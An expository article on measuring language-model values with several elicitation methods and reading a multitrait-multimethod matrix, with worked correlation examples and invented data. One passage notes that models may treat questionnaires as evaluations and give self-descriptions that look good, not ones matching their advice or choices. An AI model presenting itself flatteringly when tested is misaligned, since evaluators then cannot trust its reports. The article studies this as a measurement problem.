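# Measuring language model values with several methods at once: the multitrait-multimethod approach

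## Values, elicitation methods and why one method is not enough

The multitrait-multimethod approach tests whether psychological scores depend more on the attribute being measured or on the method used to measure it. A researcher measures several attributes, each with several dissimilar methods, and compares the scores. The approach comes from psychometrics, the science of measuring human attributes that can't be observed directly, such as intelligence, personality and values. Since at least 2022, researchers have given psychometric tests to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the same check applies to those tests.

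An LLM generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probabilities for each new token depend on all the text so far. Developers first train the model on a large amount of text. They then train it further on example answers and human judgments of its replies, which makes it respond in the manner of an assistant. People now ask these assistants for advice about jobs, money and marriages. If a model's replies consistently favour security over independence, everyone who asks it for advice is exposed to that bias, whether or not the developer intended it.

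### What a value is

Most of the vocabulary comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2023) defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Two parts of this definition are important for measurement. First, values are general. Someone who values obedience values it at work, at school and in sport, whereas an attitude concerns one object or situation. Second, values are relative, because most actions serve some values at the expense of others, and what a person does depends on which of them ranks higher.

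A model's "value" is a general priority that should guide its judgments and choices in many different situations. Psychologists would call a value a construct, meaning an unobserved attribute that a measure should capture. Using the word "value" doesn't require believing that a chatbot has feelings or goals. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) use "construct" for systematic patterns in a model's responses, without claiming that a psychological state lies behind them. They also report that researchers still disagree about whether the tests measure real underlying patterns in models or only skilled imitation of human answers.

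Schwartz's theory has ten basic values. The goals in this table paraphrase their definitions in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021).

| Value | Central goal |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking, choosing and creating independently |
| Stimulation | Novelty, excitement and challenge |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards of competence |
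| Power | Control over people and resources |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself, one's relationships and society |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature |

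The theory arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, go well together, while values on opposite sides conflict. For example, a person chasing success has less time for a friend who needs help. The theory therefore predicts how scores on different values should relate, and researchers can check those predictions.

### The Portrait Values Questionnaire

Studies of LLM values use Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) more often than any other survey. It consists of short descriptions of people. One of the benevolence portraits that Schwartz proposed for the European Social Survey begins, "It's very important to him to help the people around him", and then describes his wish to care for others. The respondent rates how much this person is like them by ticking one of six boxes, which run from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Studies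 of models usually number the boxes from 1 to 6. The benevolence score is the average over the benevolence portraits, and the averages for the ten values make up a value profile.

The questionnaire comes in versions of 21, 40 and 57 items. The longest, the PVQ-RR, can also split the ten values into 19 narrower ones. Schwartz wanted children from about age 11 and people with little schooling to be able to answer the questionnaire, so the portraits are concrete and don't identify values as the topic.

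### Correlation, reliability and validity

Most of the evidence about these measures comes as correlations. Suppose four models have each rated themselves on benevolence and have also worked through a set of dilemmas, with these invented results:

| Model | Survey rating (1–6) | Dilemmas in which it chose the benevolent option |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 20% |
| B | 4 | 40% |
| C | 5 | 30% |
| D | 6 | 50% |

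The averages are 4.5 on the survey and 35% on the dilemmas. Multiplying each model's distance from the survey average by its distance from the dilemma average, then adding the four products, gives (−1.5 × −15) + (−0.5 × 5) + (0.5 × −5) + (1.5 × 15) = 40. The largest possible total for scores with this much spread is 50, the square root of the product of the two sums of squared distances (5 × 500). Dividing 40 by 50 gives a correlation, written *r*, of 0.8. The scale runs from −1, where high scores on one measure always go with low scores on the other in exact proportion, through 0, where there is no straight-line relation, to 1. Here *r* is below 1 because models B and C rank in opposite orders on the two measures.

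Correlation does not depend on the average level of the scores. If every model had rated itself a point higher (and the scale had room for it), *r* would still be 0.8. Two methods can therefore correlate perfectly even if one of them inflates every score.

Reliability is how far a measure gives the same result when someone repeats it with the same or a very similar procedure. Schwartz reports two studies in which students filled in the PVQ twice. Their benevolence scores correlated at 0.82 over two weeks in Israel and at 0.62 over six weeks in Germany. Validity is whether a measure captures the construct it is meant to. If a model printed 5 for every portrait every time, its benevolence score would be perfectly repeatable but would not measure benevolence.

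### One value, four ways of asking

An elicitation method is a general way of getting evidence about a value. An instrument is a specific version of a method, with its own items, response format and scoring rule. For example, surveys are a method, and the 40-item PVQ with a particular set of instructions is an instrument. Most work on LLM values uses one of four methods, all of which can be illustrated with benevolence.

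In a survey, the model receives the portrait and returns a number. In the basic prompt of *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) asked the model to rate from 1 to 6 how much each person described "is like you", without giving reasons. They sent all 57 items of the PVQ-RR at once. This method is self-report, because the evidence is the model's direct answer about itself.

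A researcher can instead collect free text. The portrait might become a request for advice: "My neighbour has broken her leg. Should I give up my Saturday to do her shopping?" The model answers in its own words, and a rater scores how strongly the answer favours helping. Ren, Ye and colleagues (2024) did this in *ValueBench* with items from 44 psychological inventories, many of which cover personality or social beliefs rather than values. They had a language model rewrite each statement as an advice question, and an LLM judge (a model that rates another model's text) placed every reply on a scale from "no" to "yes". They argue that this format suits chatbots because users ask them whether they should do something, but rarely ask them to rate themselves from 1 to 5. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) describes a related method in which the model writes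 nothing, and its profile is computed from the probabilities it assigns to ready-made replies.

A dilemma makes the model choose between benevolence and another value. For example, a consultant can cover for a sick colleague tonight or polish the presentation that will decide her promotion. If the model says she should cover for the colleague, the answer counts for benevolence, and if it says she should polish the presentation, the answer counts for achievement. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presents VALACT-15K, a large set of such items built from 3,000 Reddit posts. Each post comes with five questions, and each question has four possible actions, each standing for a different Schwartz value. In one question, a mother asks what to do about her ex-partner, who plans to take their three-year-old son to his new girlfriend's house without consulting her. She could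 insist on a say in all such plans, propose a meeting to go back over their agreement, concentrate on the fun the boy will have, or remind the father of the family traditions they agreed to keep. The options carry no value labels, and not every reader would match all four to the intended values, although two experts picked out the action for a named value 91.3% of the time in a sample of 50 questions.

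Dilemma instruments differ a lot. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) describes a stricter format, in which the model gets two options and is told to choose immediately without compromising. An LLM judge then scores the model's written defence of its choice on all ten values, so the instrument is partly free-text. For *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), GPT-4o wrote situations that involve a given value, with instructions never to name that value.

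The last method is a trade-off, which measures how much of another good a model will give up for benevolence. Suppose a model manages a user's budget and can pay for a taxi to bring the user's elderly aunt to a family dinner. It pays when the fare is €20. The researcher then raises the fare until the model declines, which shows how much money the model will spend for the aunt's company. *Basic Human Values*, by Schwartz, describes a similar experiment in which students divided money between themselves and an anonymous member of their group. The cooperative choice gave the other person the equivalent of €0.80 and cost the chooser €0.20. Among students who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% cooperated, compared with 35% to 43% in the other groups. Rating benevolence high was not enough on its own, because valuing power made students less likely to cooperate. A trade-off shows how far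 one good outweighs another, which a single dilemma cannot.

Economists would call the survey rating a stated preference and the choices in the dilemma and the taxi case revealed preferences. The methods also differ in whose conduct they concern. The PVQ prompt is about the model itself, while the neighbour question is about what a user should do. Someone can recommend kindness without being kind, and it isn't obvious that a model's self-ratings have to match its advice either.

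### Why a consistent result is not enough

A model could score high on benevolence in the PVQ three days in a row without valuing benevolence, because several other things would produce the same steady score.

One reason a model's answers can be consistent is the way it generates text. Many studies set the model to pick the most probable token each time, which makes its output deterministic, as Ren and colleagues note of their own results. Repeating an identical prompt then gives an identical answer, whatever the question is about. Agreement between items in one session is also weak evidence of an underlying construct, because each answer becomes part of the text that shapes the next. For example, a model that has just answered 5 for helping the people around it is likely to answer close to 5 for loyalty to friends. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes of replies in general that if a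 superficial feature of the prompt drove the first reply, the consistency that follows comes from how the model continues text and need not reflect a construct.

The response format also produces patterns in the answers. *From Prompts to Constructs* cites findings that models agree both with "I am an extrovert" and with "I am an introvert". Those statements concern personality, but the PVQ's measurement of values is vulnerable to the same tendency. None of the 21 portraits in Schwartz's proposal describes someone who cares *little* about a value, so a tendency to answer "like me" raises all ten scores. Researchers can remove a uniform increase by subtracting the model's average rating, and Schwartz recommends a similar correction for people. This does not remove an increase that is larger for some portraits than for others.

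Wording, by contrast, usually comes up as a source of inconsistency. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, to models in three languages. Asking for step-by-step reasoning changed the results significantly, and so did changing the rule for picking tokens. A researcher who uses only one wording and one setting will miss this variation and get consistent scores that partly reflect the wording. Varying the prompt is better. Huang and colleagues used five wordings of each task and found that scores varied by 9.3% on average for the PVQ and 2.5% for the dilemmas, relative to their mean. They also gave the PVQ in Chinese, and every model's profile correlated with its English one at 0.95 or higher. These checks make it unlikely that one odd phrase or the English language produced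 the profiles, but they would not detect a habit that survives rewording and translation. For example, a model that always picked the most conciliatory-sounding action would have very stable dilemma scores.

The most serious rival explanation, at least for surveys, is trained self-description. Developers train assistants to present themselves as helpful and honest, and "helpful" and "honest" are two of the items that define benevolence in Schwartz's older value survey. A chatbot could therefore get a high benevolence score by repeating the self-description it was trained to give, and the score would stay high across languages and from one day to the next. *The Personality Trap* (2026), which deals with personality tests, raises the related worry that models treat a questionnaire as an evaluation and give the answers that look good. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior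 Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), which deals with dispositions rather than values, uses the term "alignment-shaped self-description", which fits this problem well.

The prompts can make this worse. Schwartz wrote the portraits so that respondents would not notice that values were the topic, but at least two of the five PVQ prompt wordings in *Knowing But Not Doing* stated that the test concerned Schwartz's values. The questionnaire and the average human answers are also public, so they may well be in the training data, and a model could reproduce the usual human ranking of values from memory.

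These problems don't justify abandoning surveys and relying on dilemmas instead, because the other methods have faults too. Reddit posts are also in many training sets, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Free text depends on the judge's idea of benevolence, and a price may depend on which number the researcher offered first. Every method has faults that could produce a steady score, but the faults mostly differ from method to method. A habit of answering "like me" can't explain why a model's advice favours the neighbour with the broken leg, or why it pays for the taxi. So if models that rate themselves high on benevolence also give more benevolent advice, make more benevolent choices and pay more for other people's welfare, format and wording become much weaker explanations. This works only if the methods are really different, and two questionnaires with the same six boxes are too similar.

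Researchers also need to measure more than one value. If the models that score high on benevolence score just as high on power and tradition, whatever the method, then the methods may be measuring only a general tendency to endorse things. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a single table of correlations that lets a researcher check both whether different methods agree on a value and whether they distinguish it from other values.

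For language models, three questions remain: how strongly the four methods agree when they are meant to measure the same value, how much of the variation in scores comes from the method regardless of the value, and what weak agreement would mean. Agreement could be weak because the instruments are noisy, or because each method measures something real but different, such as how a model describes itself and what it advises. The model might also have no general priority of the kind that Schwartz's definition requires, only separate habits for separate kinds of prompt.

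## The multitrait-multimethod matrix and how to read it

Psychologists in the 1950s usually rejected a test when it failed to agree with other tests of the same attribute. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a test can also be invalid because it agrees too well with tests of something else. They cited a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its subtests (memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognising mental states) correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31. But the social subtests generally correlated more strongly with subtests of general mental alertness than with each other, so the data gave no reason to think that social intelligence was separate from mental alertness.

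The same mistake is easy to make with values. If models' survey ratings of benevolence correlate at 0.50 both with the benevolence of their advice and with how much that advice favours achievement, a general tendency to endorse things could explain both correlations. Campbell and Fiske therefore required a measure to have both convergent validity, which is agreement between different methods on the same trait, and discriminant validity, which is evidence that measures of different traits don't all measure the same thing.

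Discrimination is just as uninformative without convergence. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compares psychological profiles from two tools, SEANCE and LangExtract. The two tools' scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.06 on average. Correlations between different traits were similarly low, which the paper takes as a sign that neither tool confuses distinct constructs. However, random scores would also produce low correlations everywhere.

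Campbell and Fiske describe every test as a "trait-method unit", because a score reflects both the content of the questions and the procedure for asking them. Two traits measured the same way may therefore correlate because the traits are related, or because the shared procedure pushes both scores in the same direction. Separating these explanations takes at least two traits and two methods. In the published results they collected that allowed this comparison, the method typically accounted for more of the variation than the trait did. In a 1937 study of rats, for example, hunger and thirst scores from an activity wheel correlated at 0.87. Each score's correlation with its own retest was about the same (0.83 for hunger and 0.92 for thirst), so the wheel barely distinguished the two drives.

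### Reliability and validity as ends of one scale

Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods that are as different as possible. Most real comparisons fall between the two. For example, correlating two halves of one test is slightly closer to a validity check than correlating the results of giving the whole test twice, because the halves contain different items.

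Measuring a model's benevolence by sending the same PVQ prompt twice is at the reliability end of the scale. Rewording the instructions or translating the portraits is slightly closer to the validity end, and comparing the PVQ with a different questionnaire is a bit closer still. Comparing the PVQ with the model's advice to users or its spending decisions is much closer to the validity end. The correlations of 0.95 or more that Huang and colleagues found between English and Chinese PVQ profiles are therefore mostly evidence of reliability.

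Readers need to know how different two methods are to judge the correlation between them. A correlation of 0.60 would be disappointing between two versions of the PVQ but impressive between the PVQ and a model's willingness to pay for an aunt's taxi.

### Four kinds of cell

A multitrait-multimethod matrix contains the correlation between every pair of scores. Each cell belongs to one of four kinds, depending on whether the two scores share a trait and whether they share a method. Campbell and Fiske's names for these kinds use "mono" for same and "hetero" for different.

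| Trait | Method | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Monotrait-monomethod (reliability) | Survey benevolence, measured twice |
| Same | Different | Monotrait-heteromethod (validity) | Survey benevolence and free-text benevolence |
| Different | Same | Heterotrait-monomethod | Survey benevolence and survey security |
| Different | Different | Heterotrait-heteromethod | Survey benevolence and free-text security |

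Three values measured by three methods give nine scores per model. The matrix then has nine reliabilities and 36 other correlations. Of these 36, nine pair the same value across methods (the validity coefficients), nine pair different values within one method, and 18 pair different values across methods.

### The four criteria

Campbell and Fiske give four criteria for reading the matrix. Only the first concerns convergence, and the other three concern discrimination.

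1. The validity values should differ significantly from zero and be "sufficiently large to encourage further examination". If they don't, the methods haven't converged. Both methods may be inadequate, one of them may measure something else, or the trait may not exist as a single thing that shows up across methods.

2. Each validity value should be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods that lie in its row and column. A failure means that the two scores share something other than the intended trait, or that one instrument partly measures a different trait. Campbell and Fiske admit that this requirement may seem too obvious to state, but published tests frequently failed it.

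3. Each validity value should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. Otherwise, knowing a model's survey score for security tells you more about its survey score for achievement than about its security score in dilemmas. Campbell and Fiske thought that failure here was typical of research on individual differences.

4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods are involved. If security goes with achievement in surveys but with benevolence in advice, neither result can be taken as a fact about how models' values fit together. This matters for anyone who tests Schwartz's circle of values with a single questionnaire.

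### An invented matrix, cell by cell

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher measures benevolence (B), security (S) and achievement (A) in 100 models. Each model completes a survey, answers advice questions that an LLM judge scores, and works through a separate set of dilemmas for each value. Reliabilities are in parentheses and validity values are in bold.

| | Survey B | Survey S | Survey A | Text B | Text S | Text A | Dilemma B | Dilemma S | Dilemma A |
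|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey B | (0.85) | | | | | | | | |
| Survey S | 0.33 | (0.80) | | | | | | | |
| Survey A | 0.09 | 0.36 | (0.80) | | | | | | |
| Text B | **0.60** | 0.07 | −0.09 | (0.80) | | | | | |
| Text S | 0.31 | **0.12** | −0.02 | 0.42 | (0.70) | | | | |
| Text A | −0.10 | 0.06 | **0.39** | 0.00 | 0.18 | (0.70) | | | |
| Dilemma B | **0.56** | 0.06 | −0.08 | **0.53** | 0.27 | −0.09 | (0.70) | | |
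| Dilemma S | 0.06 | **0.18** | 0.05 | 0.06 | **0.11** | 0.05 | 0.17 | (0.60) | |
| Dilemma A | −0.08 | 0.05 | **0.30** | −0.08 | −0.02 | **0.33** | 0.01 | 0.18 | (0.50) |

Benevolence passes, with validity values of 0.60 between survey and free text, 0.56 between survey and dilemmas, and 0.53 between free text and dilemmas. With 100 models, a correlation of about 0.20 differs significantly from zero at the usual 5% level, so all three are clearly positive.

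The 0.60 correlation between survey and free-text benevolence is well above the four correlations that pair benevolence in one of these methods with a different value in the other. Survey benevolence correlates at 0.31 with free-text security and at −0.10 with free-text achievement, while free-text benevolence correlates at 0.07 with survey security and at −0.09 with survey achievement. The equivalent correlations reach only 0.06 for the validity value of 0.56, and 0.27 for the validity value of 0.53. The validity values must also exceed benevolence's correlations with other values within each method, which are 0.33 and 0.09 in the survey, 0.42 and 0.00 in free text, and 0.17 and 0.01 in dilemmas. The highest of these, 0.42, is still below the lowest validity value.

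Security fails the test of convergent validity because none of its validity values (0.12, 0.18 and 0.11) differs significantly from zero. Free-text security correlates at 0.12 with survey security but at 0.31 with survey benevolence, and at 0.11 with dilemma security but at 0.27 with dilemma benevolence. The free-text security scores therefore seem to reflect benevolence. Perhaps the judge gave security points for advice such as "make sure your friend gets home safely", which mainly expresses care for the friend. The researcher should read some of the scored answers and rewrite the judge's instructions.

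Fixing the judge might not fix the problem with security, though. The survey and the dilemmas don't involve the judge, and their security scores correlate at only 0.18. This is higher than the four comparable correlations across those two methods, which are at most 0.06, but lower than survey security's correlations with survey benevolence (0.33) and survey achievement (0.36).

The correlation between security and achievement drops from 0.36 to 0.05 when one score comes from the survey and the other from the dilemmas. Campbell and Fiske read such a drop as a sign of method variance, provided that the reliabilities are comparable. In their made-up example, the correlation drops from 0.51 to 0.22. Here the survey scores probably also reflect something other than the two values, such as a tendency to answer "like me".

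Achievement is a borderline case. Its validity values of 0.39, 0.30 and 0.33 all differ from zero and easily exceed its correlations with other values across methods. But the 0.30 correlation between the survey and the dilemmas is lower than the 0.36 between achievement and security within the survey, so achievement fails one within-method comparison.

The pattern of correlations between values is partly consistent across methods. Benevolence and achievement have the lowest correlation within each method and in every set of comparisons between methods, as expected if the two values conflict. The problem is again security, which correlates slightly more with achievement than with benevolence in the survey (0.36 against 0.33), but much more with benevolence in free text (0.42 against 0.18).

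A researcher can measure this by listing the correlations between values for each method and then correlating the lists. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, call the result the profile-similarity index. For the invented data, it is above 0.99 between the survey and the dilemmas and 0.76 between the survey and free text. These figures don't mean much, because each list has only three entries. Campbell and Fiske did a similar calculation for 22 traits, which form 231 pairs, and found a correlation of 0.84 between the patterns from self-ratings and teammates' ratings. Marsh and colleagues also recommend averaging the correlations between traits for each method and comparing the averages. In the invented matrix, these are 0.26 for the survey, 0.20 for free text and 0.12 for dilemmas, which would fit a stronger method effect in the survey.

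### The correction for attenuation

Random error in either measure lowers the correlation between them. This is attenuation, and it affects the borderline result for achievement because the dilemma score has a reliability of only 0.50. The page *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* credits the standard correction to the psychologist Charles Spearman:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

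For achievement in the survey and the dilemmas, this gives 0.30 ÷ √(0.80 × 0.50) = 0.30 ÷ 0.632, or about 0.47. Nicewander (2017) explains in *Modifying Spearman's Attenuation Equation to Yield Partial Corrections for Measurement Error* that the formula amounts to raising both reliabilities to 1. The corrected figure therefore estimates how strongly error-free versions of the two instruments would correlate.

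For a fair comparison, the rival correlation has to be corrected too. Survey achievement and survey security both have reliabilities of 0.80, so their correlation of 0.36 becomes 0.36 ÷ 0.80 = 0.45. Achievement now passes, because its corrected correlation between survey and dilemmas is 0.47. The margin is too small to prove much, but it shows that noise in the dilemma scores could have caused the original failure. Security still fails, since its correlation between survey and dilemmas rises only from 0.18 to 0.26.

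The correction can mislead, partly because it assumes that the errors in the two measures are random and unrelated. If a model answers the survey and the dilemmas in one conversation, an odd early answer can affect both scores. That shared error raises the observed correlation, and the formula then magnifies the increase.

The corrected correlation also depends on which reliability goes into the formula. Johnson (1950) objected to reliabilities that come from splitting a test in half or comparing two equivalent forms. These methods count the content specific to each item as error, which makes the reliability too low and the corrected correlation too high. For example, suppose the two halves of the achievement dilemmas correlate poorly because one half is about work and the other about sport, but repeating the full set gives a reliability of 0.80. Using 0.80 in the formula gives a corrected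 correlation of 0.38 instead of 0.47.

Language models can cause the opposite problem when their output is deterministic, because repeat reliability is then 1 and the formula makes no adjustment for that measure. A researcher who cares about the effect of wording has to vary it when estimating reliability.

Another danger is treating a corrected correlation as more certain than the data behind it. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, which measures behavioural dispositions rather than values, reports a correlation of 0.40 between models' self-reported verbosity and human ratings of it. The human ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, and correcting for this raised the correlation to 0.71. But the 95% interval for the uncorrected correlation ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Stretching that interval by the same factor gives about −0.32 to 1.24,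 and no correlation can exceed 1. With only 25 models and such noisy ratings, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to perfect.

Finally, the correction removes random error but not method variance. A model that always answers "like me" does so reliably, so the correction leaves that bias in the scores. The correction also doesn't improve the instruments. When the survey is used to predict how a model will resolve these particular dilemmas, the relevant correlation is still the uncorrected 0.30.

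### Problems with reading the matrix by eye

Campbell and Fiske gave no numerical thresholds, which leaves a lot to the reader's judgment. They thought summary statistics were "neither necessary nor appropriate at this time", because they wanted the matrix to show researchers what to improve next. The best human data in their paper came from 124 trainee clinical psychologists who rated themselves and one another on 22 personality traits. For the four most valid traits, self-ratings and teammates' ratings correlated at 0.31 to 0.46. By that standard the invented achievement scores look respectable, but with 25 models instead of 100, a correlation would have to reach about 0.40 to be significant, and all three of achievement's validity values would fail the first criterion.

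Another difficulty is the number of comparisons. In the invented matrix, each validity value is compared with four correlations across methods and four within methods, which makes 72 comparisons in total. Even with good instruments, the validity value will be the lower one in some of these by chance. In the trainee data, self-rated assertiveness correlated at 0.48 with teammates' ratings of *talkativeness*, slightly more than either trait correlated with itself across raters (0.46 and 0.43). Such a small difference is a poor reason to discard two of the best measures in the study.

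Some researchers count how many comparisons succeed. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) does this for personality rather than values. Models played 75 fictional characters and public figures, and the researchers measured six facets of personality with a questionnaire, multiple-choice scenarios and open-ended answers. Across 360 tests, 99% of the validity values were significantly above zero. They were higher than the correlations between different facets measured by different methods in 79% of tests, and higher than those between different facets measured by the same method in 71%. All three criteria were met in 68% of tests.

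The average validity value was 0.73, which would look excellent on its own. The failures were concentrated in certain facets. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test, while the validity value for creative imagination exceeded its correlations with other facets measured by the same method in only 18% of comparisons. This difference isn't visible in the overall pass rate of 68%, and there is no accepted pass mark to compare that rate with.

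Reading by eye also assumes that the methods are independent. If two methods share a bias that affects every trait, the bias raises all the correlations between them, including the validity values. Campbell and Fiske therefore looked at how far the validity values rise above the correlations between different traits, because a general bias raises both. Zhang and colleagues used this reasoning to argue against a response style that moves all six facets together, but they caution that it can't rule out every shared bias. The same model produced all three sets of scores, so it may have used one stereotype of a character to fill in the questionnaire, choose actions and write answers.

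Unequal reliabilities can also distort the comparisons. As the achievement example shows, one noisy instrument lowers the validity values and makes the method effect in the other instrument look bigger than it is. A narrow range of scores has a similar effect. If nearly every assistant rates itself 5 or 6 on benevolence, there is little variation to correlate, and benevolence can seem to fail the comparisons while a value on which the models differ more passes. Campbell and Fiske considered a range that is narrow on only some traits a more serious hazard than one that is narrow on every trait.

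Marsh and colleagues address some of these problems by estimating correlations free of measurement error and then testing the criteria statistically. This requires several indicators of each value under each method. Factor models go further by dividing the scores into parts due to the value, the method and error.

### When two questionnaires count as one method

Two questionnaires with different names, authors and items can still count as a single method in the matrix. Campbell and Fiske discuss data from people who filled in a personality inventory, rated themselves on the same traits and were rated by their peers. They treat the inventory and the self-ratings as sharing method variance, which inflates the agreement between them, because both depend on how people describe themselves. Comparisons with the peer ratings were more informative. The validity values in those comparisons averaged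 0.33 for the inventory and 0.39 for the self-ratings, while correlations between different traits averaged 0.14 and 0.16.

The same miscounting happens with language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* includes a multitrait-multimethod matrix that pairs its own questionnaire with the BFI-44, a standard personality inventory, but both are self-reports on the same five-point scale. Comparing them helps check whether the new factors merely repeat familiar personality traits, and the study found that they were distinct. The comparison does not test whether either questionnaire agrees with a different kind of evidence. The study's human ratings of model behaviour provide that test.

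A matrix built from two value questionnaires will reveal some shared biases but not others. If some models tend to answer "like me" to everything, the bias will show up as a high correlation between security in one questionnaire and achievement in the other. Trained self-description is harder to detect. Suppose developers have trained some models more heavily than others to call themselves helpful. Those models will score higher on benevolence in both questionnaires, but not on security or achievement. The matrix will then show good convergent and discriminant validity for benevolence, even if those models' advice and choices are no more benevolent than other models'.

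It is better to count two measures as separate methods only if no single plausible fault could produce both scores. Two self-report scales fail this test, and so do two free-text tasks if the same LLM judge scores both using the same wrong definition of benevolence. A survey and a set of dilemmas with fixed scoring do better because they share neither a rating scale nor a judge.

However, what counts as a fault depends on the study's purpose. Campbell and Fiske note that a tendency to agree with everything, which is a nuisance to some researchers, may be the trait that others want to measure. A researcher studying how chatbots describe themselves could reasonably treat agreement between two questionnaires as a finding, but would be wrong to present that agreement as evidence of a value that also guides the model's advice and choices.

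## Turning survey answers, free text, dilemma choices and trade-offs into comparable scores

A multitrait-multimethod matrix needs one number for each model, value and method, but only surveys produce anything like that number directly. Free-text questions produce paragraphs, dilemmas produce choices, and trade-offs produce exchange rates or long lists of comparisons. Researchers need a rule for converting each of these into a score, and some rules create correlations unrelated to the models' values.

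### Surveys: averages, reversed scales and centring

The raw survey score for a value is the average over its portraits and repeated runs. Rozen and colleagues, for example, prompted each model 300 times across their five prompts at each of two temperatures, 0 and 0.7 (temperature controls how random the output is).

A model may tend to choose a particular number or position on the scale. To reduce this bias, *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* presents the scale in both directions, low-to-high and high-to-low, and averages the results. If reversing the scale makes 1 mean "very much like me", the researcher must convert each answer *x* from that version to 7 − *x* before averaging. A model that always prints 5 then scores 5 on one version and 2 on the other, which averages to the uninformative midpoint of 3.5. Reversal doesn't help with a model that always chooses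 the *words* "like me", wherever they appear on the scale.

Centring, which means subtracting the model's overall average, does help with that:

centred score = mean of the value's items − mean of all items

Suppose a model's averages are 5.2 for benevolence, 4.6 for security and 3.1 for achievement, with the same number of items for each. Subtracting its overall average of 4.3 gives centred scores of +0.9, +0.3 and −1.2. A model that agrees more strongly overall, with averages of 6.0, 5.4 and 3.9, gets the same centred scores.

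Centring can't recover differences that the model never expressed. If a model answers 6 to almost everything, its centred scores are all close to zero and their order depends on a few stray answers. Centring may also fail to remove the bias. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, gave questionnaires to 17 models and found that nearly all the correlations between Schwartz values were positive, even between values that should conflict. The pattern still didn't match Schwartz's theory after they centred the scores.

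### Free text: judges and extracted statements

The simplest free-text score is the average rating from a human rater or an LLM judge. This score depends on how well the rater or judge recognises a value in the text.

In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) took texts from ValueNet and FULCRA, two datasets whose texts were already labeled with values. They asked people how similar the texts were to their own thoughts and compared the answers with those people's scores on a values questionnaire. Only 5% of the ValueNet items and 10% of the FULCRA items matched their labels. This is a harsh test, since a sentence can clearly express security and still appeal to people who don't care much about it. But the result suggests that a label records what an annotator associates with a value, which may not be what distinguishes people who hold it.

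Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV), the method that Ye and colleagues propose, scores smaller pieces of text. In their study, another LLM wrote questions designed to bring out values, and the models answered freely. GPT-3.5 Turbo then split the answers into "perceptions", short statements that each express one evaluation and make sense on their own. A second model, ValueLlama, estimated whether each perception was relevant to a given value and whether it supported or opposed that value. ValueLlama is a version of Llama-3-8B that the researchers trained for this job. The score for one perception is:

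*w* = P(support) − P(oppose)

GPV uses this score only if the probability of relevance is above 0.5 and the classification is "support" or "oppose". Otherwise the value counts as unmeasured for that perception. The model's score for the value is the average over the remaining perceptions.

For example, suppose a model advises someone to do the shopping for a neighbour with a broken leg. GPV might extract three perceptions from this answer: helping an injured neighbour is worth a lost Saturday, neighbours should look out for one another, and reports are easier to write on Sundays. If the first has a 0.90 probability of supporting benevolence and a 0.04 probability of opposing it, it scores 0.86. If the second has probabilities of 0.70 and 0.10, it scores 0.60. The third is irrelevant to benevolence, so the answer's benevolence score is the average of the first two, 0.73.

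ValueLlama classified relevance correctly for 90.0% of 200 test items and valence (support or opposition) for 91.5%. GPT-4 Turbo scored 79.8% and 87.5%. But the items came from psychological inventories, and short questionnaire statements are probably easier to classify than statements from a rambling reply.

GPV leaves out neutral statements, so a model that gives balanced advice 18 times and clearly favours benevolence twice could score close to 1 on benevolence, the same as a model that favours it every time. Reports should therefore give the number of measured perceptions alongside the score.

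The judge may also introduce correlations between values that are not present in the models' text. In the same 17 models, the correlations between GPV scores for different values matched Schwartz's theory more closely than those between questionnaire scores did. Ye and colleagues suggest this may be because ValueLlama learned during training how values relate to one another. They count that as an advantage, but it is a serious concern for a multitrait-multimethod study, because a judge that tends to score universalism high whenever it scores benevolence high will make the two correlate regardless of what the models wrote.

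There is little evidence that GPV agrees with other text measures. Ye and colleagues applied it to 791 human-written blogs and compared its scores with counts of value-related words from a dictionary. For Schwartz's four broad groups of values, the correlations between the two measures of the same group were only 0.04 to 0.09. Only one of the four exceeded about 0.07, the minimum for statistical significance with 791 blogs. The correlations may be low because the dictionary misses values that a writer implies without naming.

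### Log-probabilities of ready-made answers

Researchers can also score text without the judge. With the Value Portrait items, they can measure how likely a model is to produce answers whose connection to a value has already been tested on people.

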